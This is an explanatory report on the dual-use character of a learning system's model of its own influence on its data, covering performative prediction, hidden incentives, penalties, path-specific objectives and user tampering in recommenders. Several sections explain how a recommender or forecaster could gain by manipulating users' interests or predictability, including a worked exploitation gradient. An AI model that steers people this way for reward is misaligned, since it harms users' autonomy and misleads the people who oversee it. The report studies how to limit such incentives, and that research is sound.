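# Dual use of a learner's model of its own influence on its data

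## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Many machine learning systems learn from the behaviour of the people who use them, and change that behaviour in the process. For example, a news recommender picks the articles that each reader sees, and its owner judges it by how accurately it predicts which ones the reader will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that such a system can raise its accuracy either by predicting its readers better or by changing its readership so that prediction becomes easier. The owner presumably wanted the first, but specified only the goal of accuracy and not how to reach it, so both methods earn the same credit.

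A designer who wants to stop the recommender from making readers more predictable has to find out, at least roughly, how its choices change them. But a good model of how readers change in response to what they see is also a guide to changing them. The dual-use problem is that the knowledge that lets a designer limit a learner's influence on its own data may also let an optimizer exploit that influence. One proposed answer is to keep the knowledge away from the system under training. Whether that helps depends on distinctions that words like "manipulation" blur.

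### Shift that the learner causes

Distributional shift is any change over time in the data a learner faces. Auto-induced distributional shift is the part that the learner's own outputs cause. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the data have shifted, but the predictor did not cause the shift. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) make the same distinction for hospitals in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the hospital's software, whereas a triage model may itself change which patients turn up.

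A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who reads. For example, an outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. A recommender can also change what a given reader clicks. Exposure to a fake story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes the reader more interested in similar stories.

None of this is bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, so the data come to contain fewer crashes, as the designers hoped. Krueger and colleagues propose testing whether the change in the data agrees with the goal behind the system. A drop in collisions does, but a narrowing of readers' tastes does not if the goal was to predict the interests they already had. The same mechanism can do harm in medicine,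 where a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, goes further and argues that the problem is a predictor's discretion over which answer to give, rather than its influence, since people consult a predictor in order to be moved by its answer. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. An answer of 10% might come true because she and they lose heart, and an answer of 90% might come true because they don't. Either answer could prove accurate once announced, so choosing between them, by whatever rule, is a decision about her company. "Limiting influence" can therefore only sensibly mean limiting some kinds of influence, or what a learner can gain by them, rather than driving all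 shift to zero.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A learner has an incentive for a behaviour when the behaviour would improve its score, whether or not the learner has desires. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three states of an incentive, and the recommender illustrates all of them.

The incentive to drive readers away is *present* if some readers are harder to predict than others, because accuracy then rises when those readers leave. Whether it is present depends on the audience and the metric, not on the algorithm the owner uses.

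The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would, given enough capacity and training, come to act on it more often than chance. If the recommender trains only on whether it predicted the current click, and nothing in its training signal reflects who comes back tomorrow, the incentive is present but hidden. The owner might then run several copies and periodically replace the least accurate with clones of the most accurate. Copies that happened to lose unpredictable readers would tend to survive. This outer loop may reveal the incentive even though the owner has changed neither the metric nor the inner training rule. Krueger and colleagues tested this possibility in simulation.

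The incentive is *pursued* when the recommender drives readers away. A revealed incentive can go unpursued because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave, or because there is more to gain from changing the interests of those who stay. This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A recommender that leaves its audience alone may have a hidden incentive, or it may be too weak to act on a revealed one. In the second case, a larger model or a longer training run could change its behaviour.

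### Policy, estimate and estimator

The *policy* is the trained rule that chooses outputs. For the recommender, it maps a reader's history to the next article. A *self-influence estimate* is a model of how the data would change if the learner behaved differently. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of readers and clicks that results from deploying a policy with parameters $\theta$, the estimate is an approximation $\hat{D}(\theta)$, which someone can compute for policies nobody has deployed. The *estimator* is whatever produces the estimate, whether that is a component of the training system, a team running experiments on live traffic, or an auditor in another organization.

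Carroll, Dragan and colleagues build such an estimate in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They use a user model, which is learned from past interactions and predicts how users will respond and change. Their network takes in the lists of items a user saw and the choices they made, and it outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they let it choose the next list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. They argue that designers should do this before deployment, when they can still reject the recommender.

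### Penalize, cut, hide

*Penalizing* influence means adding a term to the objective that lowers a policy's score as the estimated shift grows. The penalty needs a baseline because people change anyway. The baselines Carroll and colleagues use include the user's initial preferences and the preferences the same user would have developed with a recommender that shows items at random, which they treat as a stand-in for natural change. With the random-recommender baseline, the penalty requires two forecasts, one for the candidate policy and one for the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of trusted baselines will be complete, so the method will also penalize policies for some harmless changes.

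To *cut* is to score the policy as if its influence through a chosen path did not occur. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They compute the reward as if the delicate state had followed a default course, whatever the action actually did to it, and they add no penalty for changing it. This gives a path-specific objective, which counts only effects that do not pass through the delicate state. In their recommender, readers' interests are delicate and readers' loyalty is not. The system therefore gets no extra reward for clicks that come from changed interests, but it is still rewarded when readers return because it served them well.

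To *hide* is to arrange training so that no payoff from influence reaches the learner. One way to attempt this is to reward only the current click. Another is context swapping, in which Krueger and colleagues rotate several learners through copies of the environment, so that a learner that reshapes one audience has moved on before the benefit arrives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more ambitious version called consequence-invariant training. Its objective depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and developers never select a predictor based on what happened after its predictions were released.

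*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws the boundaries differently. It classes heavy penalties as a way to remove an incentive, and its definition of hiding covers any optimization on a causal model that leaves out some of the system's real influence, so a cut is a form of hiding. This report's finer division is worth keeping because the remedies require different amounts of knowledge about influence, and the dual-use claim depends on how much knowledge a remedy needs.

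Cutting or hiding an incentive also does not prohibit changes in readers, which may still occur as a by-product of good recommendations. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this because they do not want a system to block changes of mind that come from good arguments. A penalty measured against initial preferences can err in the opposite direction by rewarding a policy for keeping people as they are.

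### The claim in three premises

The dual-use claim breaks down as follows:

1. Limiting an effect requires estimating it.
2. An estimate good enough to limit the effect is good enough to exploit it.
3. An optimizer that has the estimate, and whose reward depends on the result, will exploit it.

A method that reliably limited influence without any estimate of that influence would refute premise 1. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a candidate, a question-answering system that earns a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer goes to an automatic scorer and no person ever reads it. The system does best by reporting what it expects to happen if the answer stays unread, so its designers need no theory of how readers would react. The drawback is that people who do read the answer act on a forecast for a world where no one has read it. Heitzig objects to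 counterfactual questions for this reason, since anyone who has read the answer knows that its premise is false.

Some cuts also need very little estimation. The simplest default that Farquhar and colleagues consider is to freeze the delicate state at its current value when computing the reward. They note that their defaults remove the incentive even where the estimates of the effect are inaccurate, because the modified objective contains no path from the action to the delicate state. However, both examples limit what a learner gains from influence without limiting the influence itself. For a cut to be safe, Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning incidental effects on it are unlikely to do harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this without measuring some effects. So premise 1 looks doubtful as a claim about incentives but fairly strong as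 a claim about the size of the shift.

The case for premise 2 is that the same function, $\hat{D}(\theta)$, can be used both to penalize influence and to exploit it. A designer who penalizes influence computes how far $\hat{D}(\theta)$ lies from a baseline and subtracts a penalty for that distance. An exploiter scores each candidate policy on $\hat{D}(\theta)$ and keeps the best one. This minimizes an estimate of performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) contains a version of the argument for language models.

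According to that paper, a model that understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could also write the message most likely to sway that user.

An estimate that supported a limit but gave no help with steering would refute premise 2. The best candidate may be performative power, which *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines as the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause with the algorithms available to it. A regulator could set a threshold for this single population-wide number, which does not by itself show which articles to push at which readers. But Hardt and colleagues bound it from below by measuring the effect of a particular action, so whoever makes that measurement learns of an action that changes people's data.

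The accuracy required also depends on how the estimate is used. A coarse estimate might be good enough to raise an alarm but useless for optimization. However, an exploiter needs to find only one way of influencing the data that works, while a designer who relies on a penalty needs the estimate to hold for every policy that training might reach.

Premise 3 applies only to a learner that has the estimate and whose reward depends on the result. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can forecast the effects of its own outputs without anyone optimizing it for those effects. If they are right, the premise still holds, because their predictor has the estimate but not the reward. A counterexample would be a capable learner that has an accurate estimate and would gain reward by influencing its readers, even after any penalty, but still does not influence them across repeated training runs.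 A learner too weak to find the opportunity would not count. The premise also does not imply that a learner without an estimate is harmless, since it can still find ways to influence its readers by trial and error.

### Who might exploit the estimate

"Optimizer" in premise 3 could mean the policy, the firm that runs it, or an outsider, and a safeguard against one may have no effect on the others.

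The policy can exploit the estimate even if no human intends it to. Carroll and colleagues use their user model both to compute the penalty and to simulate users while the recommender trains. Without the penalty, the recommender could learn to shift preferences by training in the same simulator. Keeping the estimate outside the policy is meant to guard against this unintended exploitation.

The firm can exploit the estimate even if the policy has no revealed incentive. Hardt and colleagues separate learning, in which a firm fits its model to the data it has, from steering, in which it moves people towards data it would prefer. For example, a video platform might reward creators for consistency so that their audiences become more predictable, or recommend addictive material to viewers. To steer, the firm can model $D(\theta)$ explicitly or run randomized experiments and keep whichever version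 earns the most. Even if every version in such an experiment were short-sighted, selecting among them would still favour influence. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a predictor by their error after deployment, because that choice would create pressure to steer the world.

An outsider can use the estimate if they have a copy of it or the means to build one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) puts a monetary value on how far cues in product descriptions sway AI shopping agents. The susceptible party here is software, but the measure has the same dual use. Auditors can use it to find out which cues sway which models, and sellers can use it to write more persuasive descriptions. The researchers released their prompts, logs and analysis code but withheld any ready-made library of optimized manipulative descriptions. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias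 and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that models a patient's mind to test treatments on the model, and an insurer that later uses the same model to estimate whether he will stick to his treatment. Controlling who can copy, query or rebuild the model might protect him from the insurer, but changing the clinic's training procedure would not.

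## What the mathematics of self-influence shows

Calculus offers a way to check premise 2, that an estimate good enough to limit an effect is good enough to exploit it. The starting point is performative risk, which is

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of a policy with parameters $\theta$ on a data point $z$, and $D(\theta)$ is the data distribution that results from deploying that policy. The parameters appear twice because they affect both the policy's answers and the population those answers are about, and steering works through the effect on the population.

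### One gradient with two terms

Most learning algorithms compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which it rises fastest, and take a small step the other way. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient of performative risk into two terms. If $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability density of $D(\theta)$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\right],$$

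with both averages taken over $D(\theta)$. The ordinary term on the left describes how the loss changes when the answers change and the population stays put. The influence term on the right describes the reverse. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$ measures how much more common the outcome $z$ would become after a small change in $\theta$, and the formula weights it by the loss on $z$. A learner that descends this term makes costly outcomes rarer, whether or not its answers improve.

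Repeated retraining, in which the owner collects fresh data and refits the policy, drops the influence term. An exploiter uses both terms.

Now suppose a designer adds a penalty $\lambda(m(\theta) - m_0)^2$, where $m(\theta)$ is the mean outcome under the policy and $m_0$ is a baseline. The gradient of the penalty is $2\lambda(m(\theta)-m_0)\nabla m(\theta)$, and

$$\nabla m(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[z\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\right].$$

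This is the influence term with the outcome in place of the loss. A penalty on another measure of distance would replace the outcome with a different quantity, but the factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$ would remain. So the exploiter and the designer both need to know how $D(\theta)$ changes with $\theta$.

Neither of them can calculate that derivative from the current data. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, estimate it by deploying slightly altered policies, changing one parameter at a time, and comparing the resulting data. Their motivating example is a seller who sets prices. A seller who ignores the influence term keeps raising prices, assuming that sales will hold up.

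A learner can exploit its influence on its data without an explicit model of the population. Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, score the current policy on the data that each altered policy produced and get the influence term directly from the differences in loss. Other methods treat performative risk as a black box and compare only the total loss after each deployment. This is awkward for a designer who wants to penalize shift, because someone must measure the shift, while an exploiter needs only the loss figures that any firm already collects.

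### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Take a video service that forecasts how many hours its viewers will watch next week. It issues a single forecast $\theta$ between 0 and 5 and queues up videos to match. Average viewing then comes to $1 + 0.5\theta$ hours, with a variance of $5 - \theta$, so a high forecast makes people watch more and makes their viewing more regular. A forecast of 0 leaves viewers as they were before the service began forecasting, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. Under squared loss, the performative risk is the squared gap between the forecast and the mean, plus the variance:

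$$PR(\theta) = (1 + 0.5\theta - \theta)^2 + (5 - \theta) = 6 - 2\theta + 0.25\theta^2.$$

If the service starts with a forecast of 0 and keeps retraining, each new forecast equals the mean that the last one produced. The forecasts run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, where retraining has no further effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls such a policy performatively stable and compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the policy. The forecast of 2 hours is correct on average, but average viewing has doubled. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can always be made to agree in this way with the outcomes they help to cause, and adds that this is not always desirable.

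Minimizing performative risk gives a forecast of 4. Average viewing then rises to 3 hours, so the forecast is off by 1, and a forecast of 3 would fit the resulting data better. The only reason to forecast 4 is its effect on viewers. It makes their viewing more regular, reducing the variance to 1, and this lowers the risk by more than the error raises it.

At $\theta = 2$, the ordinary term of the gradient is zero, so retraining stops. The influence term is −1, so an exploiter keeps raising the forecast until $\theta = 4$, where the terms are 2 and −2 and cancel.

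Suppose the designer now adds the penalty $3(0.5\theta)^2$, three times the squared shift in the mean. The best forecast drops to 1. The service would also arrive at 1 by fitting its forecast to viewing records from before deployment, and for that it needs no estimate of its influence at all. (The two remedies agree exactly only because of the weight chosen for the penalty.)

| Method | Forecast | Shift in mean | Loss | Estimate used |
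|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Minimizing performative risk | 4 | 2 | 2 | Accurate |
| The same, with the penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 | Accurate |
| Fitting to pre-deployment data | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 | None |
| Minimizing performative risk | 2.22 | 1.11 | 2.79 | Slope halved |
| The same, with the penalty | 1.67 | 0.83 | 3.36 | Slope halved |

In the last two rows, the estimated slope is 0.25 hours of viewing per extra hour of forecast, while the true slope is 0.5. The exploiter therefore underestimates its influence on viewers and forecasts only about 2.22 hours. The penalized learner underestimates the harm and raises its forecast to about 1.67 hours. Correcting the slope helps both. The exploiter's loss falls from 2.79 to 2, and the penalized learner's shift falls from 0.83 to 0.5. If the estimated slope is instead too high, at 0.75, the exploiter makes too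 high a forecast of 5 hours and has a loss of 2.25, while the penalized learner lowers its forecast to about 0.43 hours and loses more accuracy than the designer intended. An error in either direction leaves each learner worse off by its own objective.

This is good evidence for premise 2, but the example also shows a gap in it. The penalty concerns only the mean, so the designer could compute it without knowing how the forecast affects the variance. An exploiter who knew the slope of the mean but assumed the variance was fixed would choose a forecast of 2 and do no better than retraining, because all the gain from steering comes from changing the variance. A narrow estimate can therefore support a narrow penalty without showing which form of influence gains the most. The estimate would still be useful to anyone who only wanted people to watch more, and a penalty that ignores the variance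 would miss any harm from changing it.

### Whether exploitation always moves people further

In the viewing example, the exploiter shifts the mean twice as far as retraining does, but this order can reverse. Izzo and colleagues give a case in which a learner that ignores its influence and takes ordinary gradient steps on fresh data settles at twice the optimal parameter. The mean in their case moves in proportion to the parameter, so this learner shifts it twice as far as the optimal parameter would. If the same learner refits completely after each deployment, it can swing between two extreme settings for ever.

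Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out when each ordering holds for forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome. Write the probability of "yes" as $\tfrac{1}{2} + p$ and the forecast as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta$. The expected squared error is then

$$(\theta - p)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4} - p^2\right).$$

The left part is the forecaster's error. The right part is the uncertainty in the outcome, which is greatest for a coin flip and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster with no influence can reduce only the error. One that can move $p$ also gains by making the outcome more certain, even if that requires a forecast it knows to be wrong.

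Tsoy and colleagues assume that after a forecast $\theta$, the probability $p$ of the outcome becomes $\alpha\theta + (1-|\alpha|)s$, where $s$ is its value without the forecast's influence. A positive $\alpha$ means that forecasts tend to fulfil themselves, as with the placebo effect. If a drug would cure 70% of patients and $\alpha$ is 0.2, a naive forecaster, who repeats the last observed rate, announces 70%, and 70% recover. By the paper's formulas, a forecaster that minimizes performative risk announces about 77%, and about 71% recover. The expected loss falls only from 0.210 to 0.207. Slightly more patients recover, but the public hears an exaggerated figure, and it may become harder to tell which drug is best. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, the loss-minimizing announcement for this drug is 100%.

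With negative feedback the ranking flips. Suppose road A would be the quieter of two roads 70% of the time, and $\alpha$ is −0.2 because drivers flock to whichever road the service calls quiet. The naive forecast of 70% leaves road A quieter only 62% of the time. The forecaster that minimizes performative risk announces about 61%, and road A is quieter about 64% of the time. It is more accurate than the naive forecaster and also disturbs the traffic less. (If drivers react strongly and the service updates faster than they adapt, traffic can instead swing back and forth between the roads.)

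Tsoy and colleagues also consider a forecaster that is scored before people react to its forecast. Its best forecast is unbiased if only one period counts, which is the logic behind rewarding a recommender only for the current click. Counting just one more period brings back the incentive to influence people and biases the first forecast, because that influence improves the second period's score.

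These results assume a linear response, and the exact formulas also assume a forecaster that knows all the parameters. In simulations where the learner had to discover the parameters, its forecasts soon settled near the predicted values. So a designer cannot assume that dropping the influence term reduces influence. Dropping it usually does reduce influence when feedback is self-fulfilling, and recommendation may often involve such feedback, since people are more likely to watch a video that is displayed prominently.

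### Which remedies need the estimate

Penalties require a model of the learner's influence on its data, as the gradient shows. Retraining does not, but it is a poor remedy because it removes the reward for steering without controlling where the resulting shift settles. That reward is also easy to restore. If the video service tried forecasts of 2 and 2.1 and kept whichever had the lower loss after deployment, the losses would be 3 and about 2.90, so it would keep 2.1. Repeating that comparison would move the forecast towards 4.

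*Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) proposes a middle course. It treats estimating the performative effect as generally infeasible and instead adds regularization, a standard penalty on large parameter values, to ordinary retraining. In the viewing example, adding $0.5\theta^2$ to the retraining loss moves the resting point from 2 to 1 and halves the shift, without using an estimate of the effect. This is probably the best counterexample to premise 1 in this literature. It works here because small forecasts have little influence on viewers. If low forecasts had more influence than high ones, the same regularization would have increased the shift. A designer who is sure which way to shrink therefore already knows something about influence, and would also need to know the slope to choose a weight that achieves a target shift.

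Fitting to a fixed reference, such as the pre-deployment records, needs no estimate of the learner's influence and gives the learner nothing to gain from steering, but it does not bound the shift. If each hour of forecast had added 2 hours of viewing instead of half an hour, the service would still have forecast 1 hour, and average viewing would have risen by 2 hours. The forecast is also wrong by design, since even with the half-hour effect, viewers watch 1.5 hours on average when the service forecasts 1.

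A fixed reference goes stale as well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time $t$ as a mixture,

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ drifts for reasons unrelated to the policy and $\alpha_t$ (not the feedback strength above) is the weight of that outside component. Suppose, more simply, that viewing would have risen from 1 hour to 2 on its own. A service that still forecasts 1 from the old records will observe a mean of 2.5. To update its reference to 2, it has to subtract the half hour that its own forecast caused, and that requires the slope.

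So a cut that relies on a forecast of natural change needs at least part of the self-influence estimate, unless the service can observe people whom its forecasts don't reach. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes such a predictor, which forecasts what would happen if nobody had deployed the system. In one setting, developers can estimate it from outcomes recorded under deployment and data on other variables collected without the system deployed. The predictor does not minimize performative risk, but in that setting retraining does not change it. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues need the same kind of forecast unless their default course for the delicate state is a frozen value.

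A designer can sometimes cut a forecast's influence on its own accuracy by changing the question. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a stylized epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. No forecast of infections can come true. But a forecaster can correctly state what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it, and announcing those two answers changes neither. The forecaster needs to know what distancing does, but not how officials react to forecasts. The method fails if the announcement also affects infections in another way, for instance by frightening people into staying at home.

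### When there is little to exploit

The amount at stake in all this depends on how far a firm can move people in the first place. To put a number on this, Hardt and colleagues take an algorithm $f$ that the firm could deploy and average the change it would cause over all $n$ people:

$$\Delta(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(z_i, z_i^{f}\big)\right].$$

Here $z_i$ is person $i$'s current data, $z_i^{f}$ is what that data would become under $f$, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The firm's performative power $P$ is the largest value of $\Delta(f)$ across the algorithms available to it. Whoever measures $P$ must choose $d$, and that choice determines what kind of change counts.

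Hardt and colleagues formalize learning and steering as two strategies. In ex-ante optimization, a firm picks the policy with the lowest loss on data it already has. In ex-post optimization, it picks the policy with the lowest performative risk. The ex-post policy can never do worse, and Hardt and colleagues prove that its advantage is at most $4L_zP$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. Every distribution the firm could induce lies within $P$ of the current one, so any two of them lie within $2P$ of each other. Switching between them therefore changes a policy's loss by at most $2L_zP$. Applying this bound once to the ex-ante policy and once to the ex-post policy gives the total of $4L_zP$.

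Squared loss on unbounded outcomes does not satisfy the condition on $L_z$, but the viewing example behaves similarly. Fitting to the original data gives a loss of 4.25 and the ex-post forecast gives 2, so steering lowers the loss by 2.25. If the forecast had a tenth of the effect on both the mean and the variance, steering would lower the loss by only about 0.01. In that case, neither a firm seeking profit nor a designer adding a penalty would have much reason to build a self-influence estimate.

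In the market models that Hardt and colleagues analyze, power is greatest for a monopolist that can personalize its decisions to each user. Competition reduces it, and even two firms can bring it to zero if their services are interchangeable. The firms could regain it by colluding.

Low power is only partly reassuring. $P$ is an average, so a policy that transforms the lives of one viewer in a thousand may barely raise it. It also measures effects only on the chosen kind of data, so a firm with little effect on viewing hours might still have a large effect on viewers' opinions. High power doesn't show that steering benefits the firm, since Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the bound need not be tight. Researchers have to measure the power of real platforms in the field.

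### What past data can reveal

We have assumed a slope of 0.5 so far, but a firm would have to estimate it, and its records may not be enough to do so. If the video service has only ever forecast 2, its data show an average of 2 hours. That fits both a baseline of 1 with a slope of 0.5 and a baseline of 2 with no influence. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that personalized predictions do not automatically solve this problem. If a lender's score is a fixed function of an applicant's features, applicants with the same features always get the same score. The lender then can't tell whether they default because of their circumstances or because a bad score raised their interest rate. The paper shows that the lender can separate the two effects if it added some randomness to the scores, if the scoring function was more complex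 than the real relationship between features and outcomes, or if the scores came in discrete steps, so that nearly identical applicants got different ones. In every case the lender must have recorded the scores.

More data of the same kind would not help, and for some questions even experiments are not enough. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees only a user's choices and wants to know whether they reflect the user's real experience or a distorted perception of it. They prove that a user with a fixed distortion behaves exactly like an undistorted user in a different environment. Deliberately giving users bad outcomes can expose confirmation bias, since biased users stick with an option that others would drop, but the same test can fail to detect fixed distortions. To get the estimate, the designer of a system that acts on people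 may therefore have to experiment with the same influence they want to limit. That may be one reason why there is so much more theory than data. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) knew of no work that had built a real-world dataset of $D(\theta)$ by deploying different models and recording the results. They point out that such a dataset would be expensive, raise ethical problems and cover only the models someone had tried.

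## What causal diagrams show about incentives to influence

The calculations for the video service relied on knowing how far each forecast moved its viewers. Designers rarely know that before deployment, but they often know which things affect which. For example, recommendations affect interests, and interests affect clicks. A designer can draw these relationships in a causal influence diagram and use it to test for incentives. The test might show whether the learner could gain from influence, and perhaps help the designer remove that incentive, without an estimate of how large the influence is. That would be an important exception to premise 1, that limiting an effect requires estimating it.

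### A test for whether influence could pay

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the choices of an agent, which is any system that follows the policy. Utility nodes stand for what the agent's designers score, and chance nodes stand for everything else. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a diagram for a recommender, where the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The chance nodes include the reader's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the reader's opinions after seeing the posts.

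An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can change its utility by way of that variable. To check for one, take the post that an optimal recommender would show, and ask how many clicks it would get if the reader's opinions were what some other post would have made them. Suppose the best post is an angry one, which 60% of readers click. If only 40% would click it with the opinions they would have held after seeing a recipe, the recommender has an incentive on opinions. In symbols, there is an incentive on $X$ if some decision $d$ gives

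$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid o\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid o\right]$$

for every optimal policy $\pi^*$. Here $o$ is what the agent observes, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$ while everything else goes on as under $\pi^*$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to utility. The diagram alone therefore shows where such incentives are possible. The reader's later opinions lie on such a path, but their original opinions don't, because posts can't affect them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had added the requirement that the agent can affect the variable to fix an older definition, under which a chess program had an incentive to make its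 opponent resign at once, even if no move could cause this.

If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers turn out to be. If it has a path, some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the diagram doesn't show whether the real numbers do or how strong the incentive is. Neither result of the test shows whether training would reveal the incentive to the learner, or whether the learner pursues it. Both results depend on the designer having drawn the right arrows.

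### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) shows how easy it is to leave an arrow out of a causal diagram. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize its reward over many steps. In the usual formulation, the recommender's state is a record of recent recommendations and clicks, and its reward depends on new clicks. If the diagram includes only these variables, every path from a recommendation to the reward runs through the record of clicks, as the designers intended.

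Now suppose Alice and Bob, two students, have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for interests that the record doesn't capture. Since reading can change those interests, it also needs an arrow from recommendations to interests. This creates the path

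$$A_t \to I_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1},$$

where $A$ is the recommendation, $I$ the reader's interests, $S$ the record and $R$ the reward. The recommender now has an instrumental control incentive on interests. It has one even though it contains no variable for interests, so withholding a model of readers from the recommender would not remove the path.

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests, meaning that it can affect them and that doing so would raise its expected reward. This is close to what the first section called a present incentive. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in some state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests. (In a small simulation, their recommender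 did learn to polarize its users.)

The definition of exploitation is precise but hard to apply to a live platform, because nobody can train the same recommender on a public whose interests never respond to what it shows. An auditor would have to simulate that public, which requires some estimate of the influence in question. The definition may also be too broad. Suppose a recommender never plans ahead and only follows its readers' current tastes. If people come to like what they see, a run of gardening articles is better evidence that they like gardening than it would be if their interests never responded. The recommender might then keep showing gardening articles where one trained on the unresponsive public would switch to another topic, and the definition would count this as exploitation.

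Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent changes the settings of its own reward function, don't transfer to recommenders that influence their users. In reward tampering, the agent corrupts its estimate of the correct setting but doesn't change the correct setting itself. A recommender's reward function, which counts clicks, stays as the designers wrote it, but the user changes, so there are no "true" interests unaffected by the system for it to track.

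Three of the four remedies assume that the hidden correct setting has no direct effect on the state the agent sees next. This assumption fails in recommendation, because users' interests drive their clicks and the state is a record of those clicks. If the designers removed clicks from the state, the recommender could no longer learn which recommendations work.

The remaining remedy is to build a model of the user's preferences at the outset and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Everitt and colleagues propose this for their own recommender, and it removes the path through the user's later opinions. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effects of earlier posts. One way to do this is to train the model on posts offered individually. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept the idea in principle but object that the model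 will go out of date, as the video service's old viewing records did. A user who became interested in politics on their own would still see very little of it, and the designer would again need part of the self-influence estimate to update the model.

### Scoring actions as if the delicate state had taken its own course

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues generalizes the frozen preference model. Improving the reward function may not be enough to protect delicate state. For example, there may be no defensible way to rank people's political views, or the law may forbid deliberately influencing a variable, such as the market price of an asset.

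1. Divide the world into the delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$, such as readers' loyalty, which the agent may influence freely.
2. Choose a default action $\bar{a}$, such as a random recommendation, and assume some policy for the agent's later actions.
3. Forecast $Z_{\bar{a}}$, the course that the delicate state would take after the default action.
4. Score each real action $a$ by the reward it would earn if the delicate state followed $Z_{\bar{a}}$ and everything else responded to $a$.

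The agent then maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}]$. In the diagram, this deletes the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. Both must be deleted, because otherwise a recommender could influence a user's interests by changing their loyalty. The forecast also must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, because that would restore a path from the action to the delicate state.

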